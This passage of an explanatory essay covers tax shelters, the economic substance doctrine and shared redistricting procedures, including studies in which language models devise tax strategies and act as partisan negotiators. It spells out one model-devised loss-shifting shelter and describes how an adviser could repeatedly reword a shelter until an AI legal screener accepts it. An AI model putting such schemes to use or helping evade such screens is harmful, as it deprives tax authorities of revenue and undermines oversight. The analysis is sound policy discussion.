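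The models were also mediocre at inventing strategies. When the researchers removed one step, the models at best supplied a correct replacement slightly more than half the time. The researchers then gave two earlier models only the law, the facts and the goals. A tax expert judged that 11 of the 36 strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

One of the 11 appears to be new. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 percent of a fund with two investments, one of which must gain whatever the other loses. The fund sells the losing investment at a $100 loss, $90 of which goes to the taxpayer. Other people then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10 percent. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the other investment at a $100 gain, $10 of which goes to the taxpayer. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $80. Selling both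 investments in one year avoids the rules that Congress wrote against such pairs.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no earlier description of this strategy, but advisers keep their plans secret, so someone may already have used it. The expert's top grade meant that the strategy worked under the law supplied in the prompt, but a court might still reject it.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so their scores are a poor guide to what an adviser could get from a model today. Because of the risk of misuse, the researchers published only five of the 36 strategies, though they shared the full set with IRS researchers. The paper also describes a 2025 project by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles in which virtual agents explore a formal model of the law, and unusually profitable sequences of actions flag possible loopholes. This approach again requires the laborious translation of law into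 a formal model, which language models were supposed to avoid.

### The two-part test and its penalty

A government that finds a shelter can write a rule against it, but by then taxpayers may have used it for years. The economic substance doctrine lets a court disallow the benefit anyway. It goes back to a U.S. Supreme Court decision of 1935, *Gregory v. Helvering*, which ignored a corporate reorganisation that met the terms of the statute but served only to avoid tax. Congress wrote the doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both parts of a test:

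1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, also apart from federal income tax.

"Transaction" includes a series of transactions, so a court can judge the whole plan even if every step looks ordinary. Jones's scheme would probably fail both parts. He controls the hotel before and after the trust buys its share, and the purchase benefits him only by raising the basis. A court that disregarded the purchase would tax the $79 gain.

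A taxpayer who fails the test owes the unpaid tax and a penalty of 20 or 40 percent of it. The lower rate applies only if the taxpayer adequately disclosed the transaction when filing the return, as National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) explains. Liability is strict, so an honest belief that the plan was lawful is no defence.

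STEALTH left penalties out. If every audit defeats the scheme, a 40 percent penalty changes its fitness from d × (1 − s) to d × (1 − 1.4s). The scheme then loses money on average only when s, the chance of an audit, exceeds 71 percent. With a 20 percent penalty, the threshold is 83 percent. This calculation ignores fees, interest and reputational damage, but it suggests that penalties deter little unless audits are common. *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (Hess, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that partnerships grew from 29 percent of US business entities in 2003 to almost 40 percent in 2020, while their audit rates fell sharply.

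### Project Soy and the word "relevant"

In April 2026, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the 2010 provision, according to *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine*, by McElroy, Forst and colleagues. The court's opinion, *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), describes how Liberty Global, the American part of a telecommunications group, wanted to sell a Belgian business to its British parent in 2018 without paying tax on a gain of $2.4 billion.

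American companies can treat a gain on the sale of a foreign subsidiary as a dividend, up to the subsidiary's past earnings. Since a 2017 tax reform, they can deduct many such dividends. Congress intended the deduction only for earnings exempt from a separate tax on foreign income. But that tax applied only if the subsidiary had an American shareholder on the last day of the tax year.

The first three steps of Liberty Global's plan, called Project Soy, created $4.8 billion of artificial earnings. The fourth step was the sale, on 28 December. No American shareholder remained on the last day of the year, so the earnings escaped the separate tax, but they still turned the whole gain into a deductible dividend. This was the sixteenth version of the plan that the company and its advisers had drawn up.

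Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps of its plan failed both parts of the economic substance test, but argued that the test did not apply. Section 7701(o) covers only transactions to which the economic substance doctrine is "relevant", and requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the section. The company argued that the doctrine could not override literal compliance with the tax code and did not cover the basic business transactions that made up the plan.

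In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), two of the three judges held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit Congress did not intend. Judge Allison Eid dissented. She thought courts must decide separately whether the doctrine is relevant, by examining how earlier courts had used it, and that the majority's approach gave the government a "blank check" to attack transactions it disliked. On 17 August 2026, the full court voted nine to three not to rehear the case.

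The US Tax Court had already sided with Eid's reading of the statute. In *Patel v. Commissioner*, Judge Jones (2025) wrote for a unanimous court that judges must separately determine whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant. The court still upheld the penalties against the taxpayers. Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon, had set up small insurance companies to cover his own businesses. The businesses could deduct their premiums, and the insurers could exclude up to $1.2 million (later $2.2 million) of premiums a year from tax. Patel's assistant asked his advisers for the maximum the businesses could pay in. The businesses paid these insurers over $4.5 million in years when their ordinary commercial insurance cost between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. Bloomberg Law's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court imposed the 40 percent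 penalty rate on another business owner with a similar arrangement.

### Why a standard can cover unforeseen schemes

The law professor David Weisbach made the best-known case for such standards in "Formalism in the Tax Law" (1999). Kaplow had recommended rules for common situations and standards for rare ones. Weisbach pointed out that in tax law, a rare transaction doesn't stay rare if a rule taxes it too lightly. Even if a rule taxes 99.9 percent of today's transactions correctly, advisers can sell the other 0.1 percent to everyone who would benefit.

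Legislators who rely only on rules must write provisions for transactions that hardly anyone uses yet, and each new provision can interact with the others in unexpected ways. With a standard, a court can deal with a strange transaction when it appears, so the rules need to work only for ordinary business and can stay simpler. A U.S. House committee argued in a 2010 report, which the Tenth Circuit quoted, that no one writing a system of rules alone could foresee every transaction.

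Project Soy supports this argument. The tax reform became law in December 2017, and Liberty Global was exploring the mismatch by June 2018. The Treasury issued a retroactive regulation to close the gap in 2019, but a judge struck it down because the public had no chance to comment. The economic substance standard still applied to the scheme, even though it contains no provision about the last day of the tax year.

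But Liberty Global had conceded the hard questions. A company with a real but modest business reason for a plan could make a court decide what counts as "substantial", and neither *Liberty Global* nor *Patel* gives much guidance on that.

### Honest taxpayers, long cases and divided judges

A company may not know whether a court will accept its tax plan. According to Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*, the American Forest & Paper Association counted four competing tests for whether the economic substance doctrine is relevant, one each from the trial judge, the appeals majority, the dissent and the Tax Court. Steptoe, a law firm, complains in *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* that the majority gave no clear framework.

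This uncertainty matters because Congress often wants people to do things for tax reasons. Eid cited a provision that lets companies transfer clean-energy tax credits. The majority accepted that the doctrine doesn't apply when Congress deliberately grants a benefit to a transaction with no other economic effect. A court therefore has to decide what Congress intended, and that intent can be as vague as the idea of a "fair" electoral map.

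A list of exempt transactions would help honest companies. Congressional staff gave examples in 2010 of basic business choices that the doctrine was not meant to disturb. However, the Tenth Circuit refused to let such choices protect a larger plan, because advisers would then include them in every shelter. That seems right for a plan like Project Soy, where one party carried out linked steps in four days. Uncertainty about the doctrine falls mainly on taxpayers whose plans save a lot of tax and do little else. The strict liability penalty is harder to defend, since even a taxpayer who took careful advice on an unsettled question must pay it.

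Litigation is also slow. Liberty Global carried out its plan in December 2018, and the appeals court finished with the case nearly eight years later. *Patel* concerned tax years from 2013 to 2016. A rule might not have been cheaper, though, because the parties in *Liberty Global* also disputed the Treasury's regulation. Whether standards cost more overall depends on how many schemes they deter, which can't be determined from two lawsuits.

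Different judges may also reach different results. All three judges who voted to rehear *Liberty Global* were Republican appointees, though two other Republican appointees voted against rehearing, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026). Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* notes that the Tax Court generally follows the appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's appeal, so it could apply different tests of relevance to identical plans in different states. A Supreme Court ruling or a clearer definition of "relevant" from Congress would remove this difference between states without turning the whole standard into a rule.

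### Giving the standard to software

Software could apply the standard more cheaply and consistently than judges, but the simplest way to program the standard would make it easy to evade. Suppose a program accepts any transaction whose expected profit before tax is at least 10 percent of the tax it saves. An adviser with a plan that saves $100 million in tax can add an investment expected to earn $10 million, and the plan will pass even though its purpose has not changed.

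A language model could weigh the facts without a fixed threshold, but Claude 4 accepted more than half of the sabotaged strategies. When models graded complete strategies, their grades agreed only weakly with the expert's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two graders rank everything in the same order, was 0.48 for o3 and Gemini and 0.30 for Claude.

Better models would make fewer mistakes, but an adviser could still search for those that remain. Blair-Stanek and colleagues used a similar process for legitimate reasons when they prepared the test set, showing their legal analyses to the models and dealing with each valid objection until o3 and Claude accepted all 193 steps as viable. An adviser could do the same with a shelter, rewording the business purpose or adding a harmless step after each rejection. With free and unlimited access, the adviser could have a program try thousands of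 versions overnight.

It is much harder to find a plan that a court will accept by trial and error. Liberty Global could revise its plan sixteen times in private, but it could put only one version before a judge, years later and at great expense. The judge could also ask for the company's emails and question its executives about their reasons, whereas a program that reads only the description of a transaction has just the information the adviser chose to include.

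Advisers can train their own software to predict what judges will do. The Tax Court's approach to relevance may make this easier than the Tenth Circuit's, because the Tax Court's relies on patterns in earlier cases. The same predictability would help honest companies, and it is hard to help them without also helping the advisers.

Software is safer when used to choose which returns people should examine. STEALTH's designers wanted it to give auditors early warning, and Blair-Stanek and colleagues hope that language models will help governments close loopholes before taxpayers use them. A tax authority can keep a screening program secret and change it often, which it could not fairly do with the legal test for penalties. Advisers would still learn something about the program from which clients the authority audited. But if the program missed a plan, an auditor could still find it another way,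 and a court could then disallow it.

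## Letting rival parties share the drawing of districts

A judge can apply a standard such as economic substance because the judge is independent of both sides. In redistricting, the parties often can't agree on an independent arbiter, and fairness scores are a poor substitute when mapmakers can satisfy them with an extreme map. Some researchers have therefore turned from defining a fair map to designing procedures in which two parties draw the map together. Each party pursues its own advantage and limits what the other can do.

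The idea comes from a way of sharing a cake in which one child cuts it and the other chooses a piece. The first child has a selfish reason to cut evenly, so no adult needs to measure the slices. Districts are harder to share than cake because a district's value to a party depends on where the remaining voters end up.

### I cut, you freeze

The best-known procedure comes from Pegden, Procaccia and Yu (2017), in *A partisan districting protocol with provably nonpartisan outcomes*. Wesley Pegden also helped to prove the random-walk theorem that Duchin used in Pennsylvania. "I cut, you freeze" works like this:

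1. One party draws a complete map of the state.
2. The other party picks one district on that map and freezes it, which makes it final.
3. The party that has just frozen a district redraws the rest of the state however it likes and hands the map back.
4. The parties keep taking turns until every district is frozen.

Each party draws about half of the final districts, but its rival decides which of them survive.

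Suppose Democrats have 35 percent of the vote in a state with four districts, as in the Utah example, and mapmakers can group voters together wherever they live. If the Democrats draw first and both sides play as well as possible, the game can go as follows:

| Who draws | Democratic share in the unfrozen districts | What the rival freezes | Winner of that seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70, 70, 0, 0 | a district with 0 | Republicans |
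| Republicans | 47, 47, 47 | a district with 47 | Republicans |
| Democrats | 93, 0 | the district with 0 | Republicans |
| – | 93 | (the last district) | Democrats |

The Democrats draw districts with no Democrats in them because they expect to lose whichever district the Republicans freeze, and they want it to use up as many Republican voters as possible. The Republicans spread the Democrats evenly so that every district the Democrats can freeze has a Republican majority. If the Republicans froze a district that was 70 percent Democratic on the first turn, the Democrats would get their one seat sooner.

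Democrats also win one seat if the Republicans draw first. Without the procedure, a Republican mapmaker could win all four seats, and a Democratic one could win two.

For a state with very many districts, Pegden and colleagues proved that a party with a share α of the vote wins this share of the seats:

```
2α²             if α is at most 1/2
1 − 2(1 − α)²   if α is more than 1/2
```

A party with 40 percent of the vote would get 32 percent of the seats, but could get 80 percent if it drew the map alone. Seats aren't proportional to votes, and small parties do badly, with 20 percent of the vote earning only 8 percent of the seats. But the same formula applies to both parties, and a party with most of the votes always wins at least half of the seats, even when there are few districts.

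These results ignore geography. In a real state, nobody can draw a district with no Democrats, and if one party's supporters outnumber the other's in every neighbourhood, that party wins every district whatever the procedure. The model also counts a district with 50.1 percent support as won, although a real party would want a safer margin. Pegden and colleagues expect reasonable results in practice and little advantage from drawing first, though they don't expect the exact formula to hold.

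### Why a party freezes its rival's districts

A simpler procedure would let each party draw a district and freeze it itself. If geography is ignored, the result is closer to proportional, because a party with just over 30% of the vote can secure three of ten seats. However, each party could draw half of the districts as it wished, perhaps to pack a minority group or protect a favourite incumbent.

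An earlier procedure by Zeph Landau, Oneil Reid and Ilona Yershov has a similar weakness. An independent person divides the state in two, and each party draws the districts on one side. Each party can get at least the average of its best and worst possible results for that division, but each will probably gerrymander its own side.

*Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* therefore treats it as crucial that the frozen district comes from the other party's map. Pegden and colleagues measured how much this rule limits a party's control. In a state with n districts, given any group of people large enough to fill one district, either party can keep any single district from containing more than 2/√n of the group. The limit is half the group with 16 districts and a fifth with 100. With Utah's four districts it is the whole group, so the theorem gives no protection there.

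A party can keep within the limit by spreading the group evenly across the districts it draws and, when choosing a district to freeze, picking one with few of the group's members. Each such freeze leaves the group slightly more concentrated in the rest of the state, so the limit is higher than an even split would give.

Unlike the formula for seats, this theorem holds when districts must be connected. The freezing part of the strategy also works under any rules about shape, since the party only has to choose a district from its rival's map. The theorem is therefore probably a more reliable guide to a real state than the formula.

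But a party could use the same strategy to split a community that wants to stay together. In a chamber with 100 districts, a town large enough to fill one district could be divided so that no district contains more than a fifth of its residents. Although the procedure stops one party from packing the town, either party can still crack it, so a separate rule about keeping towns whole would be necessary.

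### Drawing half-districts for a rival to pair

To divide a state into N districts under the define-combine procedure, one party draws 2N half-districts of equal population, and the other then pairs neighbouring halves to form the districts. Palmer, Schneer and DeLuca give the mathematics and their simulation results in *Supplementary Material for A Partisan Solution to Partisan Gerrymandering*.

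Suppose a state needs three districts, and party A has 80, 60, 55, 45, 40 and 20 percent of the vote in the six halves. Ignoring the rule that paired halves must touch, the result depends on who pairs them:

| Who pairs | Pairs | A's share in each district | Seats for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 80 + 40, 60 + 45, 55 + 20 | 60, 52.5, 37.5 | 2 |
| Party B | 80 + 60, 55 + 40, 45 + 20 | 70, 47.5, 32.5 | 1 |

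Each party has half of the vote, and whichever one pairs the half-districts wins two seats. When B chooses the pairs, it puts A's two strongest half-districts together. When A chooses, it joins its strongest half-district to a weak one so that it wins the combined district.

Maxwell Palmer explains in BU Today's *Can Algorithms Lick Politicians' Gerrymandering?* that this makes ordinary packing backfire. If Republicans draw two halves that are 80 percent Democratic, Democrats can pair each with a half that leans Republican by a smaller margin and win both resulting districts.

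So the party that draws the halves should choose the map that leaves its rival with the least useful choices, even if another map looks better on its own. The easiest way to do that is to make the halves alike. If A had 51 percent of the vote and could spread its voters freely, it would give itself 51 percent in each of the six halves, and B would lose all three seats however it paired them.

A minority party can't do this, but it still has options:

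| A's share of the vote | The halves A draws | A's seats after B pairs them | A's seats if it drew the map alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51, 51, 51, 51, 51, 51 | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 51, 51, 51, 51, 18, 18 | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 98, 70, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |

With 40 percent of voters, A creates narrow majorities in four halves, more than B can cancel. B pairs two of them with the halves where A has 18 percent, but must pair the other two with each other, so A wins that district. With 30 percent, A could create only three narrow majorities, and B could cancel all of them. A therefore packs enough supporters into one half to win the district whichever half B pairs it with.

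Palmer and colleagues worked out the general result for a state with many districts and no geography. The party that draws the halves wins every seat if it has at least half of the vote. If its vote share V is between a third and a half, its share of the seats is 4V − 1, and if V is below a third, its share of the seats is V. In this model, the procedure protects a majority from a minority that draws the halves, but it does not restrain a majority that draws them.

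Which party draws first also matters a great deal. When there are three districts, a party with 40 percent of the overall vote wins one seat if it draws the halves and none if its rival does. Under "I cut, you freeze" it would win one seat whichever party went first. On theory alone, "I cut, you freeze" is the better procedure.

But a party can't spread real voters so freely, and define-combine makes it harder. A half-district covers less ground than a district, so the party drawing it has fewer distant voters to choose from. Only a simulation with real maps can show how much this helps.

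### Simulated results in 44 states

Define-combine is much easier to simulate than a long series of turns because it has only two moves. Palmer and colleagues simulated it for the 44 states with more than one congressional district, using votes from the 2020 presidential election. They ran one short-bursts search inside another. The outer search generated sets of halves, and for each set the inner one searched for the rival's best pairing and used the result to score the set. In states with seven or fewer districts, the program checked every possible pairing.

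The table shows how many seats Democrats won in some of these states, depending on which party drew the map alone or drew the halves:

| State | Seats | Republicans alone | Republicans draw halves | Democrats draw halves | Democrats alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 15 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Pennsylvania | 17 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 12 |
| Texas | 38 | 8 | 19 | 17 | 28 |
| New York | 26 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
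| South Carolina | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Utah | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All 44 states | 429 | 137 | 211 | 249 | 334 |

When one party drew every map alone, the choice of party changed the result by 197 seats. Under define-combine, the choice of who went first changed it by 46 seats, adding up the differences state by state. In Ohio, the gap fell from ten seats to one. The procedure also worked well for three state senates. In Wisconsin's senate, 15 of the 33 seats depended on which party drew the map alone, but under define-combine none depended on who went first.

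Utah, Kansas and Mississippi, which have four districts each, were the exceptions. In each state, the Democrats won two seats if they drew the halves and none if the Republicans did, the same result as if the party drawing the halves had drawn the whole map alone. A coin toss over who goes first would therefore decide two of the four seats. With so few districts, define-combine would not have settled the dispute in Utah.

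Going first was usually an advantage, but in California, Florida and Texas the party that paired the halves did better. These states have the most districts, and therefore the most possible sets of halves to search, so the program may have been worse at finding good ones there. An earlier version of the study sampled maps at random, and both parties won more seats when the researchers switched to short bursts. Parties with better software might therefore find a larger advantage than the simulations did.

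Comparing the results with actual maps is less flattering. Palmer and colleagues measured partisan bias, the distance from an equal split of seats if the vote were tied, in states where the 2020 race was fairly close:

| Who drew the actual map | Bias of actual maps | Bias under define-combine |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Independent commission | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| Court or court-appointed expert | 4.7% | 7.4% |

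By this measure, define-combine improves on maps drawn by legislatures but not on those by commissions and courts. The comparison is harsh on the procedure because the simulated parties cared only about seats and followed few rules, while real mapmakers have other aims and more constraints. Still, a state whose independent commission already works well has little reason to replace it.

### Language models as the rival parties

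Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to automate a version of "I cut, you freeze" in *Agentmandering*, with one language model acting as a Republican negotiator and another as a Democratic one. On each turn, a program generates 100 maps of the unfrozen area without regard to party. One model chooses a map and the other freezes a district on it, and they swap these tasks for the next turn.

The order of play made little difference, as the theory predicts. The results were also nearly as stable when simple rules replaced the language models, so Li and colleagues attribute the stability mainly to the procedure. But neither side could draw its own map. A party that must choose among 100 neutral maps has far less room to cheat than one that can search millions, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the original procedure would withstand a determined mapmaker.

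The scores are also a weak test of fairness. The "Bias" score is the average Democratic margin across the districts, which hardly depends on where the boundaries are. The "Unfairness" score is the share of residents whose party loses in their own district. It was 34.8 percent in Pennsylvania, compared with about 37 percent for ordinary random maps. However, packing can lower this score, because in a district where 90 percent of people support one party, very few are on the losing side.

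The reported stability needs checking too. Li and colleagues ran the Pennsylvania game in batches of between 10 and 500 games. The batches' average population deviation ranged from 4.11 to 4.84 thousandths, but the standard deviation they give for each batch is at most 0.0031 thousandths. The averages therefore differ by up to hundreds of standard deviations, which shouldn't happen if the same process produced every batch.

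*A Bisection Protocol for Political Redistricting* proposes a different game, in which the players take turns cutting pieces of the state in half until each piece is a district. Like the theorems on seats in "I cut, you freeze", its analysis of the best strategies is limited mainly by leaving out geography.

Researchers have also applied fair-division theory to school attendance zones. Ariel Procaccia, who helped design "I cut, you freeze", has worked with two colleagues on zones with guarantees for different demographic groups. *Envy-Free School Redistricting Between Two Groups* (2026) continues that work. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share. This approach sets a condition on the finished zones rather than having the groups bargain over them, so it still depends on correctly measuring what each group wants from a school.

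### Choosing a map by lottery

A state could also take the choice away from both parties by selecting a map at random from a large set of possible maps. A party choosing from a million maps will take the one that favours it most, but random selection will usually give it a typical one.

North Carolina tried a version of this in September 2019, after a court struck down close to half of the state's legislative districts and gave lawmakers until 18 September to redraw them. WRAL's *In Senate redraw, lottery machine picks district maps at random* reports that state senators scored computer-drawn maps and then used a lottery machine to choose among them. A House committee told its staff to pick the maps that best met the court's criteria from thousands that Jowei Chen had generated, then select one at random, according to Speaker Moore's *Randomly selected map modeled by Democratic Party’s expert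 to consider incumbency*.

The lottery chose only the starting map. Lawmakers had already decided how to score the maps, and Carolina Journal reported that the Senate committee could still change the one selected. The House committee also planned adjustments, and the court allowed it to consider where incumbents lived. A party could accept a random starting map and then recover some of its advantage through small changes, each with an innocent explanation.

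Even if nobody alters the winning map, the parties can fight over the rules that produce the ensemble. In the nine-precinct state, a lottery would give party A a two-in-three chance of a second seat if the rules kept the top row whole, but only a one-in-three chance if they kept the bottom row whole. Both rules sound neutral, but choosing the first over the second doubles A's chance. In Utah, the way the code treated a single county had a similar effect on the ensembles.

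Choosing a map at random from an ensemble doesn't make the ensemble representative. Someone could make a thousand trivial changes to a favourite map and then choose fairly among the results. *Redistricting Algorithms* (Becker and Solomon, 2020) cautions that the common suggestion of having a computer draw the map has several problems.

Some legal requirements are also hard to put into the code. Becker, Duchin and colleagues (2021) noted in *Computational Redistricting and the Voting Rights Act* that earlier methods enforced simple rules such as equal population but had not dealt with the bans on racial gerrymandering and on diluting minority votes. A lottery using those methods could easily have produced an unlawful map.

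### When both parties want the same thing

Sharing the work limits each party only where their interests conflict. The theorems assume that every seat one party gains is a seat the other loses, but sitting legislators from both parties may prefer safe districts to a chance of winning more. In the example with six halves, pairing 80 with 60, 55 with 45, and 40 with 20 gives A shares of 70, 50 and 30 percent in the three districts. Each party gets one safe seat, and the middle one is competitive. Two incumbents, one from each party, could agree to this map even though whichever party pairs the halves could win two seats.

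Palmer and colleagues think define-combine would probably reduce the protection of incumbents when the parties disagree about which ones to protect. That seems right, but define-combine wouldn't stop parties that agree from protecting them. Neither would commissions with equal numbers from each party, and the researchers cite evidence that such commissions can produce maps that protect incumbents.

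Third parties have even less protection. Pegden and colleagues designed their procedure so that a commission could consist only of people from the two major parties, with no independents. Supporters of a smaller party would have no turn, and both major parties might want to split an area where it was strong. Li and colleagues leave elections with more than two parties to future work.

A racial minority also has no turn of its own. Its neighbourhoods stay together if that helps one of the parties enough, and otherwise they can be split by the cracking strategy that "I cut, you freeze" permits. Palmer and colleagues suggest that a state could fix certain districts in advance and use define-combine for the rest. Since *Callais*, however, fixing majority-minority districts this way is more likely to be an unlawful use of race.

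### Why a party would agree to it

No state appears to have adopted either procedure. Palmer and colleagues reported that neither "I cut, you freeze" nor the earlier proposal by Landau and his co-authors had been used in practice. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of predicting outcomes, and designed define-combine so that politicians could simulate its results before agreeing to use it.

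Better predictions could also discourage politicians from adopting define-combine. In the simulations, Texas Republicans won 30 of the 38 seats when they drew the map alone and 19 or 21 under define-combine. A party that controls the legislature can run the same simulations and see how many seats it would give up.

The procedure has a better chance where neither party can act alone. Washington's commission has two voting members from each party, so they have to agree anyway. But Washington has less to gain than most states. Palmer and colleagues measured how close each competitive state's actual map and its simulated define-combine result were to the midpoint between the two parties' best maps. Washington was one of only two states where the actual map was closer.
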